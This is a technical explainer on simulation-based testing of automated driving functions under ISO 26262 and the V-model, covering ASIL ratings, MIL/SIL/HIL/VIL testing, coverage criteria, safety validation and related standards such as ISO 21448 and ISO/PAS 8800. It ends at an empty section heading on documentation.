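# Simulation-based testing of automated driving functions under ISO 26262 and the V-model

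## The V-model, ISO 26262 and the forms of simulated testing

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human, at least under stated conditions. Those conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, make up its operational design domain (ODD). Carmakers and their suppliers test these systems on roads and tracks and in simulation, where a computer stands in for some or all of the vehicle and its surroundings. Simulated testing begins before a prototype exists and continues through tests of the finished control units on a rig, where they are wired to a simulation of the rest of the car.

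Road driving alone could not supply the evidence. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that an ADS has a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A later change to the software can require new evidence. Road tests also expose other people to the failures that engineers are trying to find. In simulation, a team can repeat a dangerous situation, vary it slightly and run many variants in parallel. However, every result depends on models of the road, the traffic, the sensors and the car.

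The V-model is a development process drawn as a V, with specification and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the V-model as its reference process model.

### What ISO 26262 covers, and which edition applies

ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. It adapts IEC 61508, an older and more general standard, to cars. The first edition appeared in November 2011. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2011), now withdrawn, shows that this edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, of December 2018, added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, and guidance on semiconductors. It has twelve parts. Part 3 covers the concept phase, Part 4 the system as a whole, Part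 5 hardware, Part 6 software and Part 7 production and operation. Part 8 covers supporting processes, including the division of work between companies and how far to trust a software tool such as a simulator.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 applies today. ISO confirmed *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) at its 2024 review and has also marked it for revision. ISO is preparing a third edition. The 12-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) opened on 14 October 2026 and runs into early January 2027. ISO opened ballots on the drafts of Part 5 and Part 10 (the guidelines) on the same day.

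The available records for other parts are older. Entries from the spring and summer of 2026 list Parts 1, 4, 7 and 9 as working drafts whose comment period had closed. These entries predate the October ballot, so the parts may have joined it since. The German standards institute DIN dates the start of work on the new Part 3 to October 2024 and lists it under a changed working title, "Product development at the item level". DIN has similar entries for Part 6 and for Part 11, which covers semiconductors. It is too early to plan around a publication date. In July 2026 the training firm Omnex (2026) forecast this ballot stage for late 2027 and publication for the second quarter of 2028, but at least three parts went to ballot a year earlier than forecast.

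According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, companies have no direct legal duty to follow ISO 26262, but the industry treats it as the state of the art and the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping refers to it. Requirements in China are becoming stricter. A trade-press article by 董 (2026), *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考*, describes three mandatory national standards, including one on automatic emergency braking, that require a review of functional-safety documents under GB/T 34590, the Chinese counterpart of ISO 26262.

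### Down the V: from a hazard to a safety goal

Engineers describe the whole vehicle function at the top left of the V, and write software routines and lay out circuits at the bottom. Each level on the left produces a specification, and the opposite level on the right tests the result against it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 4* (2018) presents the V as a "reference process model" that companies fit into their own way of working, and describes system design as iterative, so a team that rebuilds and retests its software every night can still follow the V.

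Work begins by defining the item, the system or group of systems to which the company will apply the standard. One example is a motorway driving system that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while the person in the driver's seat looks at something else. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping has allowed such systems at up to 130 km/h since January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). The example system's automatic braking can go wrong in two obvious ways: the car brakes without cause, or it fails to brake when it should.

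The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers combine each hazard with a driving situation to get a hazardous event, and they rate the event on three scales. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the end points:

- **Severity** is the harm the event could do, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** is how often the vehicle finds itself in the situation concerned, from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability).
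- **Controllability** is the ability of the driver to avert the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The vehicle's own electronics do not count. Other people on the scene, such as the driver behind, can.

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least strict) to D (strictest). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) replaces the standard's lookup table with an equivalent sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, and needs no safety goal. The zero classes lead to no ASIL. Of the 36 combinations of the other classes, one gives D, three give C, six give B, eight give A and eighteen give QM.

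The following example applies the rule to the braking function. The ratings are illustrative, and a real analysis would divide the situations much more finely.

| Hazardous event on a motorway | S | E | C | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking without cause, traffic close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Weak, brief braking without cause, same traffic | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |
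| No braking at all as the car closes on slower traffic | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Gentle braking works, but full braking fails in a rare emergency | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| The same failure in an assistance system, with the driver watching | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | QM |

The ASIL for unwanted braking therefore depends on how hard the car brakes and who is behind it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) places some types of unwanted deceleration under ASIL D and others under C. The ASIL for failing to brake also varies with the deceleration. Schrade, in a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, found that the brake system must guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D, while high decelerations generally belong to lower levels. Although hard braking saves lives in an emergency, it probably gets a lower level because of exposure, since a car needs gentle braking on every trip but full braking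 very rarely.

The last two rows differ only in controllability. A failure that needs no safety goal when the driver is attentive becomes ASIL B when the driver is not. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* predicts a similar shift to higher ASILs for automation in general, because drivers will be less available to help.

These ratings leave room for judgement, which the industry has tried to narrow. The German carmakers' association VDA publishes standard exposure tables. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a method and example results for systems that control a car's motion, though it covers only collision hazards in passenger cars and builds on the 2011 edition. *Risk Management Core* (2023) makes the more basic criticism that ISO 26262 leaves the estimate of risk implicit and merges it with the decision on how much rigour to apply. The paper accepts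 that this worked for driver assistance but separates the two steps for automated driving. The criticism seems fair, because an engineer who sees "ASIL D" on a test plan can tell how strict the work has to be but not how likely a crash is.

For every hazardous event above QM the engineers then write a safety goal, a top-level requirement from which, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes, all later safety requirements descend. For the motorway system, two would do:

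1. The system shall not brake hard without cause (ASIL D).
2. The system shall brake when the traffic ahead requires it (ASIL D for ordinary braking, ASIL B for the additional force of an emergency stop).

These goals conflict. A system that brakes at the slightest sign of danger rarely fails to brake when it should, but it often brakes unnecessarily. In an assistance system, the designers can have the function switch off whenever its electronics seem unreliable, which leaves the driver in charge. When nobody is watching the road, switching the function off violates the second goal.

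### The rest of the descent, and the climb back up

Engineers derive a functional safety concept from the safety goals. It states what the system must do to meet them but does not yet specify the technology. For the first goal, it might require two independent sensing channels to agree before the car brakes hard. The technical safety concept turns this into an architecture that specifies which control unit compares the channels, how quickly it must do so, and what happens if one channel stops sending data. It also specifies the hardware-software interface, which defines exactly how hardware and software exchange signals. Hardware engineers then follow Part 5 and software engineers follow Part 6, each with a smaller V of their own. The finished hardware and software are integrated under Part 4 on the ascending side of the main V.

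The usual pairing looks like this, from the top of the V to the bottom:

| Specification on the way down | Matching test on the way up | What the test would examine in the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goals (Part 3) | Safety validation (Part 4) | Whether the complete car, in traffic, avoids dangerous braking and dangerous failures to brake |
| Functional safety concept (Part 3) | Vehicle integration and testing (Part 4) | Whether a false alarm in one sensing channel leaves the car's speed unchanged |
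| Technical safety concept (Part 4) | System integration and testing (Part 4) | Whether sensors, control unit and brakes together block the false request in time |
| Hardware-software interface (Part 4) | Hardware-software integration and testing (Part 4) | Whether the program reads the brake-pressure signal correctly on its real control unit |
| Software safety requirements (Part 6) | Testing of the embedded software (Part 6) | Whether the finished program rejects a request that only one channel supports |
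| Software architecture (Part 6) | Software integration and verification (Part 6) | Whether modules hand each other the request in the right units and order |
| Software unit design (Part 6) | Software unit verification (Part 6) | Whether the comparison routine gives the right answer for each kind of input |
| Hardware requirements and design (Part 5) | Hardware integration and verification (Part 5) | Whether a voltage drop triggers a clean reset instead of a corrupted signal |

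Every row except the top one is verification, in which engineers compare a result with its specification. Verification also takes place on the left side of the V, before there is anything to run. For example, Part 4 requires engineers to verify that the technical safety requirements are consistent with the functional ones, which they can do by review. Safety validation takes place once the item is in the vehicle and has to provide evidence of functional safety with respect to the safety goals themselves.

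The standard separates verification from validation because a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Suppose the specification allows the system 300 milliseconds to cancel a false braking request, and the system takes 250 on the rig. It passes verification. But if 250 milliseconds of full braking at 130 km/h is enough to make the driver behind swerve, the specified limit is wrong, and testing against that limit cannot reveal the error. Simulation cannot reveal it either if the simulator's pass criterion comes straight from the specification.

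Each requirement's ASIL applies on both the design and testing sides of the V-model. Among other things, it determines how strongly ISO 26262 recommends each test method.

### A broken system and a system that reaches its limits

ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that flips, and systematic failures, such as a programming error. It "does not address the nominal performance" of the electronics, and the same words appear in the scope published with the draft third edition of Part 8.

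This leaves a large gap for automated driving, because a system can cause a crash while every part works as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which it defines as freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a function's limits or by foreseeable misuse, with no fault present. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, makes the same distinction in slightly different terms. It uses "functional safety" for hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and "operational safety" for hazards without system faults, such as missed detections, fog, low sun and errors by the occupants.

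Either braking hazard can arise from a fault, which ISO 26262 covers, or from a limitation in a system that is working as designed, which is a SOTIF problem. The motorway system may brake without cause because a damaged chip corrupts the braking request, or because the radar picks up a strong reflection from a steel gantry over the road and the software, working as written, treats it as a stopped vehicle. It may fail to brake because the control unit loses power, or because the camera software has never learned to recognise a lorry lying on its side.

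Engineers test malfunctions and limits differently. To examine a malfunction, they can introduce a fault into the system and keep the traffic scene ordinary. To examine a limit, they leave the system intact and look for scenes it cannot handle. They know roughly which components can fail, but nobody has a complete list of the unusual situations that can occur on motorways.

Rating the risk is also harder. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, explains that one can define the risk of a functional limit from the severity of the harm and the probability of meeting the critical scenario. Some studies estimate that probability from records of human driving, but an automated car may keep different gaps and choose different lanes, and so meet different situations. *Risk Management Core* found that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for risk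 evaluation, so it offers little alternative.

The boundary between the two standards is not always clear. If a neural network misses an overturned lorry because somebody mislabelled the training images, engineers can classify the failure as either a systematic development fault or a limitation of the function. If a company assigns such cases to neither team, testing will not reveal that gap in responsibility.

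### Model, software, hardware and vehicle in the loop

Simulated tests differ in how much of the real product takes part. Engineers distinguish four forms:

- In a **model-in-the-loop (MIL)** test, a model of the driving function runs in a simulated environment. The production code need not exist yet.
- In a **software-in-the-loop (SIL)** test, the real software runs on an ordinary computer, again in a simulated environment. (In IEC 61508 the letters SIL stand for "safety integrity level", which has nothing to do with this.)
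- In a **hardware-in-the-loop (HIL)** test, the software runs on the real electronic control unit (ECU), the embedded computer that will go into the car, while a rig simulates the rest of the vehicle and the road.
- In a **vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL)** test, a real vehicle on a track or test bed reacts to partly simulated surroundings. The car may brake hard on an empty track for a lorry that exists only in its sensor data.

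Lambertenghi and colleagues divide any such set-up into six components: the scenario (road and weather), the other road users, perception, localization (the estimate of the vehicle's own position), actuation, and the control unit with its software. The typical arrangements are listed below, with the control unit and its software treated separately.

| | MIL | SIL | HIL | VIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
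| Driving software | Model only | Real | Real | Real |
| Control unit | Absent | Absent; ordinary computer instead | Real | Real |
| Road and weather | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real track or test bed, often with virtual additions |
| Other road users | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Mostly simulated |
| Sensor signals | Simulated | Simulated | Mostly simulated; some rigs include real sensors | Simulated, real or mixed |
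| Position signals | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real or simulated |
| Brakes, steering and vehicle motion | Simulated | Simulated | Mostly simulated; some rigs include real brakes or steering | Real, within the limits of the track or test bed |

These arrangements are only typical. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the labels do not determine which components are real. One company's HIL rig may feed the control unit a finished list of objects ("lorry, 80 metres, stationary"), while another's may play a film to a real camera. Both are HIL tests of the braking function, but only the rig with the camera could reveal that the system fails to recognise an overturned lorry, and only if the filmed lorry looks enough like a real one.

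Tests in all four forms can also be divided into closed-loop and open-loop. In a **closed-loop** test, the simulated world responds to the driving function. When the car brakes, the gap to the lorry stops shrinking, and the next camera image shows the new distance. In an **open-loop** test, engineers play a fixed recording to the software and note its output. Open-loop tests are simple to repeat, and the recordings can come from real roads, so the sensor data contain real dirt and glare. But if the software requests braking, the recording does not change, and from then on the images no longer match what the car's camera would see. An open-loop test can show that the braking request came half a second late, but engineers need a closed-loop test to find out whether the car would have hit the lorry.

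## What ISO 26262 requires of tests at each level of development

ISO 26262 sorts tests by the part of the product being tested, not by where the test runs, such as on a hardware-in-the-loop rig. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) matches the standard's four levels of development to four levels of testing: unit, component, system and vehicle. At the lower levels, testers look at the internal structure of the code, and many of their tests need no road scene. To test the routine that compares the radar's braking request with the camera's, for example, an engineer needs two input values and the correct output. At the upper levels, testers judge the system by its external behaviour, and an automated driving function shows little relevant behaviour without traffic.

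### How to read the method tables

The standard grades test methods in tables with one row per method and one column per ASIL. "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

The choice of methods depends on the row numbers as well as the marks. Clause 4.3 distinguishes consecutive rows (1, 2, 3) from alternative rows (1a, 1b, 1c). For consecutive rows, a team applies all the recommended methods or explains in writing why a substitute meets the same requirement. For alternative rows, the team chooses a suitable combination of methods, preferring those with higher marks, and writes a rationale for the choice. The combination may include methods that the table does not list.

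*Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE*, a handbook from Ansys, which sells simulation and code-generation software, reproduces the Part 6 tables and shortens this rule to "AND" for consecutive rows and "OR" for alternative ones. The "OR" is slightly too permissive, because one highly recommended ("++") method is enough only if the team can show that it meets the requirement on its own. The test tables in Part 6 use alternative rows, so a "++" method is not mandatory, but a team that skips one should expect an assessor to read its reasons closely.

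### Testing the software, from single units to the finished program

A software unit is the smallest piece of a program that engineers test by itself. Clause 9 of Part 6 covers units, Clause 10 their integration, and Clause 11 the finished embedded software. The table below lists some of the methods, with the marks for ASIL A, B, C and D in that order.

| Method | Units | Integration | Finished software |
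|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | ++ ++ ++ ++ | ++ ++ ++ ++ | ++ ++ ++ ++ |
| Interface test | ++ ++ ++ ++ | ++ ++ ++ ++ | not listed |
| Fault injection test | + + + ++ | + + ++ ++ | ++ ++ ++ ++ |
| Resource usage evaluation | + + + ++ | ++ ++ ++ ++ | not listed |
| Back-to-back comparison of model and code | + + ++ ++ | + + ++ ++ | not listed |
| Static code analysis (without running the program) | ++ ++ ++ ++ | ++ ++ ++ ++ | not listed |
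| Formal verification (mathematical proof) | o o + + | not listed | not listed |

In fault injection, testers deliberately corrupt a value or a signal. ISO 26262 highly recommends it ("++") only at ASIL D for tests of a single routine, but at every ASIL for tests of the finished program.

A requirements-based test starts from a written requirement, but the engineer still has to choose the inputs. For unit tests from ASIL B upwards, Part 6 highly recommends two techniques for choosing them. Equivalence classes divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, so that one value can stand for each group. Boundary analysis adds values at and just beyond the edges of the groups. If a routine accepts braking requests from 0 to 100 per cent, sensible inputs would be −1, 0, 50, 100 and 101.

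In a back-to-back comparison, engineers feed the same inputs to the design model and to the code and compare the outputs. This links a MIL test to a SIL test, because a difference means that something went wrong between the model and the code. Matching outputs do not show that the model is correct. If the model treats every strong radar reflection as a stopped vehicle, the code will too, and the comparison will pass.

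Ansys argues that a team can skip this comparison on the development computer, and the review of the generated code, if its code generator is qualified, meaning it has gone through the standard's checks on software tools. The argument is reasonable for the step from model to source code, but it does not cover the compiler, which turns the source code into instructions for a particular processor. Ansys' own workflow still includes a final round of tests on the target processor.

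**Structural coverage** measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Part 6 grades three measures for units:

| Measure | A | B | C | D | What the tests must do for full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + | Execute every statement |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Take every branch of every decision |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | + | + | + | ++ | Show that each condition can change the decision by itself |

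The difference between the last two matters for the motorway system. Suppose it should brake hard if the radar and the camera both report an obstacle, or if a separate emergency channel does. A tester could reach full branch coverage with two cases: radar and camera both report an obstacle, and nothing reports one. If the programmer had typed "or" where "and" belonged, the program would pass both. MC/DC needs at least four cases here, for example these:

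| Radar | Camera | Emergency channel | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | brake |
| no | yes | no | do not brake |
| yes | no | no | do not brake |
| yes | no | yes | brake |

The second case exposes the error, because the faulty program brakes on the camera's signal alone. Such braking could directly violate the ASIL D goal against unwanted hard braking.

At integration level, coverage is measured more coarsely, by the functions and the calls between functions that the tests have executed. Both measures are rated "+" for ASIL A and B and "++" for C and D. Part 6 sets no minimum percentage. A team that finds its coverage insufficient writes more tests or justifies the gap by other means. In model-based development, it may also measure coverage on the model if it can show that the result is representative of the code.

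Coverage shows which parts of the program no test has reached, but it cannot reveal a missing requirement. If nobody thought of overturned lorries, the program has no code for them, so the coverage report shows no gap.

### From the test computer to the control unit

Engineers run most unit and integration tests on ordinary computers because these are cheap and plentiful. Clauses 9.4.5 and 10.4.7 of Part 6 allow this if the test environment suits the objectives of the test, taking the target environment into account. If the team doesn't test in the target environment, it must analyse how the source code, the object code (the compiled program) and the environment differ from those of the target, and use the analysis to specify additional tests on the target in later phases.

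For the motorway system, such an analysis might start with four differences:

- **Numbers.** Suppose a routine works out the stopping distance by squaring the speed in centimetres per second. At 130 km/h the square is about 13 million. It fits easily into the 32-bit integers of a PC. On a small controller with 16-bit integers, which stop at 32,767, the calculation overflows at about 6.5 km/h.
- **Timing.** A simulation on a PC can wait until the braking routine has finished. In the car the result has to arrive on time while other programs compete for the processor.
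- **Memory.** A PC has memory to spare, so a program that needs too much can run there without trouble and crash on the control unit.
- **Signals.** On the PC, the simulator hands the program a clean number for brake pressure. In the car that number comes from a sensor through driver software, and it may arrive late or not at all.

Ansys similarly warns its users that they have to check number sizes, available memory and the longest possible running time on the target, as well as how the target's compiler divides integers. According to footnotes to ISO 26262's method tables, testers can properly assess some aspects of resource usage only on the target or on an adequate emulator of its processor.

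A SIL pass therefore supports only the claim that this source code, compiled for this computer, gave the right outputs for these inputs. That is useful evidence about the program's logic, but even many more SIL runs would not show that the braking request will leave the control unit in time.

The simulated road also differs from the real one. One can read the "test environment" in the two clauses as including the simulated road, but neither clause gives a method for comparing a simulated radar echo with a real one. ASAM, an association that develops standards for automotive testing and simulation, makes the general point in *Automotive Industry Insights* that developers have to check a model against real-world experiments before anyone can judge the value of its results. A team therefore needs to analyse the simulated road as well as the compilers and processors.

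How much to repeat on the target also depends on cost. Luckeneder, Kaindl and Korinek, from TU Wien and the supplier Bosch, treat the choice of hardware platform for automated unit tests as a matter of cost, within the limits set by ISO 26262. Engineers can save money by writing each test once and running it on both the development computer and the target. Ansys' tools, for instance, translate tests from the first for use on the second.

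By the time the software is complete, the choice of environment narrows. Clause 11 calls for evidence that the embedded software meets its safety requirements when it runs in the target environment. Table 13 of Part 6 grades the places to obtain that evidence:

| Test environment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a Hardware-in-the-loop | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| 1b Electronic control unit network environments | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
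| 1c Vehicles | + | + | ++ | ++ |

A network environment connects several control units. It may be a bench with some or all of the car's electrical systems, a "lab-car", or a set-up that simulates messages from missing units. MIL and SIL do not appear in the table. Engineers can reuse their SIL test cases at this stage, but not the SIL results.

The recommendation to test in the vehicle is stronger for ASIL C and D. All three environments are rated "++" for the software behind the motorway system's ordinary braking, which is ASIL D. They are still alternatives, so a team can argue for using fewer than three, but it needs a better argument to leave out the vehicle at ASIL D than at ASIL A.

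### Putting the system into the car

Part 4 applies once engineers combine hardware and software. Clause 7 divides this work into three steps. Its tables mostly list types of test and leave the team to choose where to run them.

| Step | Main kinds of test | Where engineers can run them |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-software integration (7.4.2) | Requirements-based, fault injection, back-to-back, performance, interface, resource usage and stress tests | Test bench or HIL rig |
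| System integration (7.4.3) | Largely the same kinds, plus tests of the communication between the system's parts | HIL rig or network of control units |
| Vehicle integration (7.4.4) | Requirements-based, fault injection, performance and communication tests; long-term tests and user tests under real-life conditions | Mostly the vehicle |

The performance tests measure the accuracy and timing of safety mechanisms, not how well the car drives. For example, they check whether a mechanism cancels a false braking request within the 300 milliseconds allowed.

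In Part 4's back-to-back tests, engineers give the same inputs to the real component and a simulation model, then compare the results. The model serves as the reference, so an error in it can make a correct component look faulty or hide the same error in the component.

A HIL rig can run most tests in the first two steps. It is less suited to long-term tests and user tests under real-life conditions. These tests are meant to find problems nobody anticipated, such as a connector that works loose after a winter of driving, and a simulator can produce only the effects that somebody has built into it.

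### Safety validation

Clause 8 of Part 4 covers safety validation. The team has to test the vehicle against its safety goals and show that the safety concepts were appropriate. It does this in a representative context, following a plan with test procedures for each safety goal and pass/fail criteria.

Validation also checks the hazard analysis. The team evaluates controllability and other assumptions behind the ASILs that it can examine only in the finished vehicle. In the earlier example, weak, brief braking without cause received ASIL B partly because the driver behind could normally cope. If drivers in a validation test often fail to cope, the rating was too low, and the development and testing based on it were not rigorous enough.

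Carmakers sell one model with many engines, wheelbases and tyres, and they cannot validate every combination. Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020), in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, read Clauses 8.4.1 and 8.4.2 as accepting one representative variant, and propose to use the worst one. Their method computes a figure for how dangerous each variant would be in a given situation. For a powertrain fault that accelerates the car in a slippery bend, the figure for each axle is

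P = (F∥² + F⊥²) / Fμ²

where F∥ is the driving force along the tyre, F⊥ is the cornering force across it, and Fμ is the greatest force that friction allows. Above 1, the tyres lose their grip. The variant with the highest P becomes the test car. On a dry, straight road, where the tyres hold, the worst variant is the one with the greatest acceleration in relation to grip, which may be a different car. The method also works for unintended braking, with braking forces in place of driving forces.

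This worst-case approach is a sensible way to limit the work on powertrains and brakes. It is not enough for automated driving, because the variant with the most dangerous brakes may not have the worst view of the road. A camera may sit higher in one body style, or behind a different windscreen. Schranner and colleagues themselves warn that the approach does not guarantee complete verification.

A research project on an autonomous race car shows how Clauses 7 and 8 can divide the work for a driving function. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a supervisor, a separate program that checks each trajectory the car's planning software proposes. The plan has three parts:

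1. Engineers test the supervisor's interfaces after integration and verify it against its own requirements (Clause 7).
2. They expose the complete system to as many critical scenarios as possible, some with injected faults, to see whether the supervisor intervenes when it should (Clause 8).
3. They drive the car in the field, mainly for "no-fire tests", in which the supervisor should stay silent (also Clause 8).

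The division suits each method because critical scenarios are rare and dangerous on a real road, while ordinary driving is common there and contains disturbances that a simulator would lack. It also matches the motorway system's two conflicting goals.

Clause 8.4.3 leaves the choice of validation methods open. It lists repeatable tests with set procedures and pass criteria, analyses, long-term tests, user tests under real-life conditions, and reviews. Simulation appears only among the examples of repeatable tests and analyses. A HIL result can contribute to safety validation, but it is hardly enough on its own, because the safety goals concern the item in its vehicle. A vehicle-in-the-loop test comes closer to being enough because it uses a real car.

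### Does the standard require simulation?

Companies that sell test equipment often suggest that ISO 26262 requires simulation. Allen (2018), a test-systems specialist at the HIL rig maker dSPACE, wrote that the standard "recommends simulation at all levels" and that a HIL simulator is "absolutely necessary" for verifying software safety requirements. dSPACE's own page, *ISO 26262 for HIL Simulation*, makes the weaker claim that HIL simulation is highly recommended.

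The standard names simulation in several places, with different weight:

- For verifying the system architecture (Part 4, Clause 6.4.9), simulation has "+" for ASIL A and B and "++" for C and D. Prototypes and vehicle tests are an alternative with the same marks.
- For verifying the hardware design (Part 5, Clause 7.4.4), simulation is one of the methods. As Siemens, which sells software for this work, points out, the clause does not really specify what to simulate.
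- For verifying the software architecture (Part 6, Clause 7), simulation of the design's dynamic behaviour has "+" up to ASIL C and "++" for ASIL D.
- For unit tests (Part 6, Clause 9), MIL, SIL and HIL appear in a note as examples of possible environments.
- For the finished software (Part 6, Clause 11), HIL has "++" for every ASIL.
- For safety validation (Part 4, Clause 8), simulation is an example.

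It is therefore fair to say that ISO 26262 recommends testing control units with a simulator, but not that it requires this. Allen's phrase "absolutely necessary" conflates testing on real control units with connecting them to a simulator. Clause 11 does call for tests in the target environment, which means real control units, but the simulator is optional because Table 13 also lists vehicles and networks of control units.

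In practice, though, Allen's claim is nearly true for automated driving. Testers need to see what happens when a sensor fails at 130 km/h with a car close behind, and to repeat the test after each software change. An ASIL D team would probably struggle to write a convincing rationale for doing all of that on the road. Allen also accepts the method's limits, calling real test drives "still a must".

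Clause numbers in older vendor texts may be out of date because they refer to the 2011 edition. Allen puts item integration under Clause 8 of Part 4, which was correct for that edition. ISO's contents list for the 2018 edition puts integration in Clause 7 and safety validation in Clause 8. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing in the Context of ISO 26262* (Himmler, Lamberg and Beine, 2012) also describes the 2011 edition. It accurately reports that the standard names HIL as a suitable environment for unit and integration tests, but it also calls the standard "mandatory for passenger car development worldwide". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, contradicts the claim that the standard is mandatory and adds that type approval does not depend on it.

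*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, by an ASAM study group, describes the standard's strategy as a combination of real and virtual tests and recommends that the next edition extend and renew it. The group is not neutral, since it offers its own catalogue of test methods as the basis, but the standard's tables support the recommendation because they rate HIL "++" without specifying how good the simulated traffic has to be.

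### Performance limits and learned components

Because ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, the method tables of Parts 4 and 6 have no clear place for what can be some of the most valuable simulation testing in a project. For example, a team might search a million simulated kilometres for scenes that confuse an intact camera system and find dozens. The tables don't clearly cover that search, although they would cover disconnecting the camera in one ordinary scene, which is a standard fault injection test.

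Learned components are harder to fit into the V-model, which pairs each test with a specification, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a lorry looks like. Developers instead train a neural network on many labelled images, adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs fit the labels.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, identified five problems in applying the V-model to automated vehicles: the absence of a driver, complex requirements, algorithms that may behave differently from run to run, systems that learn from examples, and the need to keep operating after a failure. They argued that when a system learns from examples, the training data in effect replace the requirements. A tester then has no independent document to test against, and cannot read the learned rule in the network to check whether it is sensible.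 For example, a network might have learned to recognise lorries by their rear lights, and would then fail to recognise one lying on its side.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the 2011 edition assumes developers can specify a component's behaviour fully and check each refinement against the level above, whereas a training set is only a sample. Many of the methods for software units also assume hand-written code. For example, a network's program is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, so a single photograph can execute nearly every statement and bring structural coverage close to 100 per cent, whether or not the network can recognise an overturned lorry.

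Neither paper rejected the standard. Koopman and Wagner proposed pairing the complex driving function with a simpler monitor that engineers could specify and test conventionally. The race car's supervisor follows the same idea. Salay and colleagues recommended requirements for training data, partial specifications where full ones are impossible, and limits on using machine learning for an entire driving function.

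The monitor is attractive because it allows the method tables to be applied to part of the system again. It can check that a planned path keeps its distance from every detected vehicle, but not from a lorry that no sensor channel has recognised. It is therefore a good safeguard against planning errors, but it helps with perception errors only if it can detect objects independently.

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, a 2019 literature review, predicted that the new edition of ISO 26262 and the early version of the SOTIF standard would probably provide a way to handle autonomous vehicles. That was optimistic, and ISO has since published three further documents, each addressing part of the criticism.

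ISO 21448:2022, the full SOTIF standard, assumes that the specification is incomplete. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test known hazardous scenarios directly under Clause 10 and look for unknown ones under Clause 11, for instance through long drives or randomised simulation. The aim is to make both groups small enough. Clause 13 extends the search to cars already in use.

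"Small enough" needs a number, and the standard's annexes give guidance on deriving one. A common calculation assumes that hazardous events occur at random at a constant rate. To show with confidence C that the rate is below λ, a team needs a test without any such event that lasts

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

If the limit is one unwanted hard braking in 100,000 hours and the confidence is 95 per cent, the required test time T is about 300,000 hours, or 30 million kilometres at 100 km/h. Simulation could supply these hours cheaply, but they count only if the simulated traffic resembles the traffic the cars will encounter and the simulated sensors fail where the real ones would. ISO 21448 lists simulation among its methods but does not grade it by ASIL, so the team itself has to show that the simulation meets these conditions.

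ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and comes closest to what Salay and colleagues had recommended. It gives data sets a life cycle, with requirements, design, verification and maintenance. For the motorway system, a data requirement might call for examples of lorries on their side, showing the roof and the underside, by day and by night. The document covers both systematic errors in AI components and shortcomings in their output, so it applies to a mislabelled lorry whichever of the two the company considers it to be. Developers still lack a complete specification and have to argue, from the data and the test results, that the remaining errors are acceptable. The strength of that argument is limited by how closely the data match conditions on the road.

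**ISO/TS 5083:2025** addresses the automated driving system as a whole. It succeeds ISO's 2020 technical report, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*, and also concentrates on level 3, where a person must take over on request, and level 4, where nobody has to take over within the system's operational design domain. It combines functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity in one design, verification and validation process that leads to a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The safety case can use both the HIL test with the disconnected camera and the million simulated kilometres as evidence for different claims.

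## What carmakers and suppliers must document

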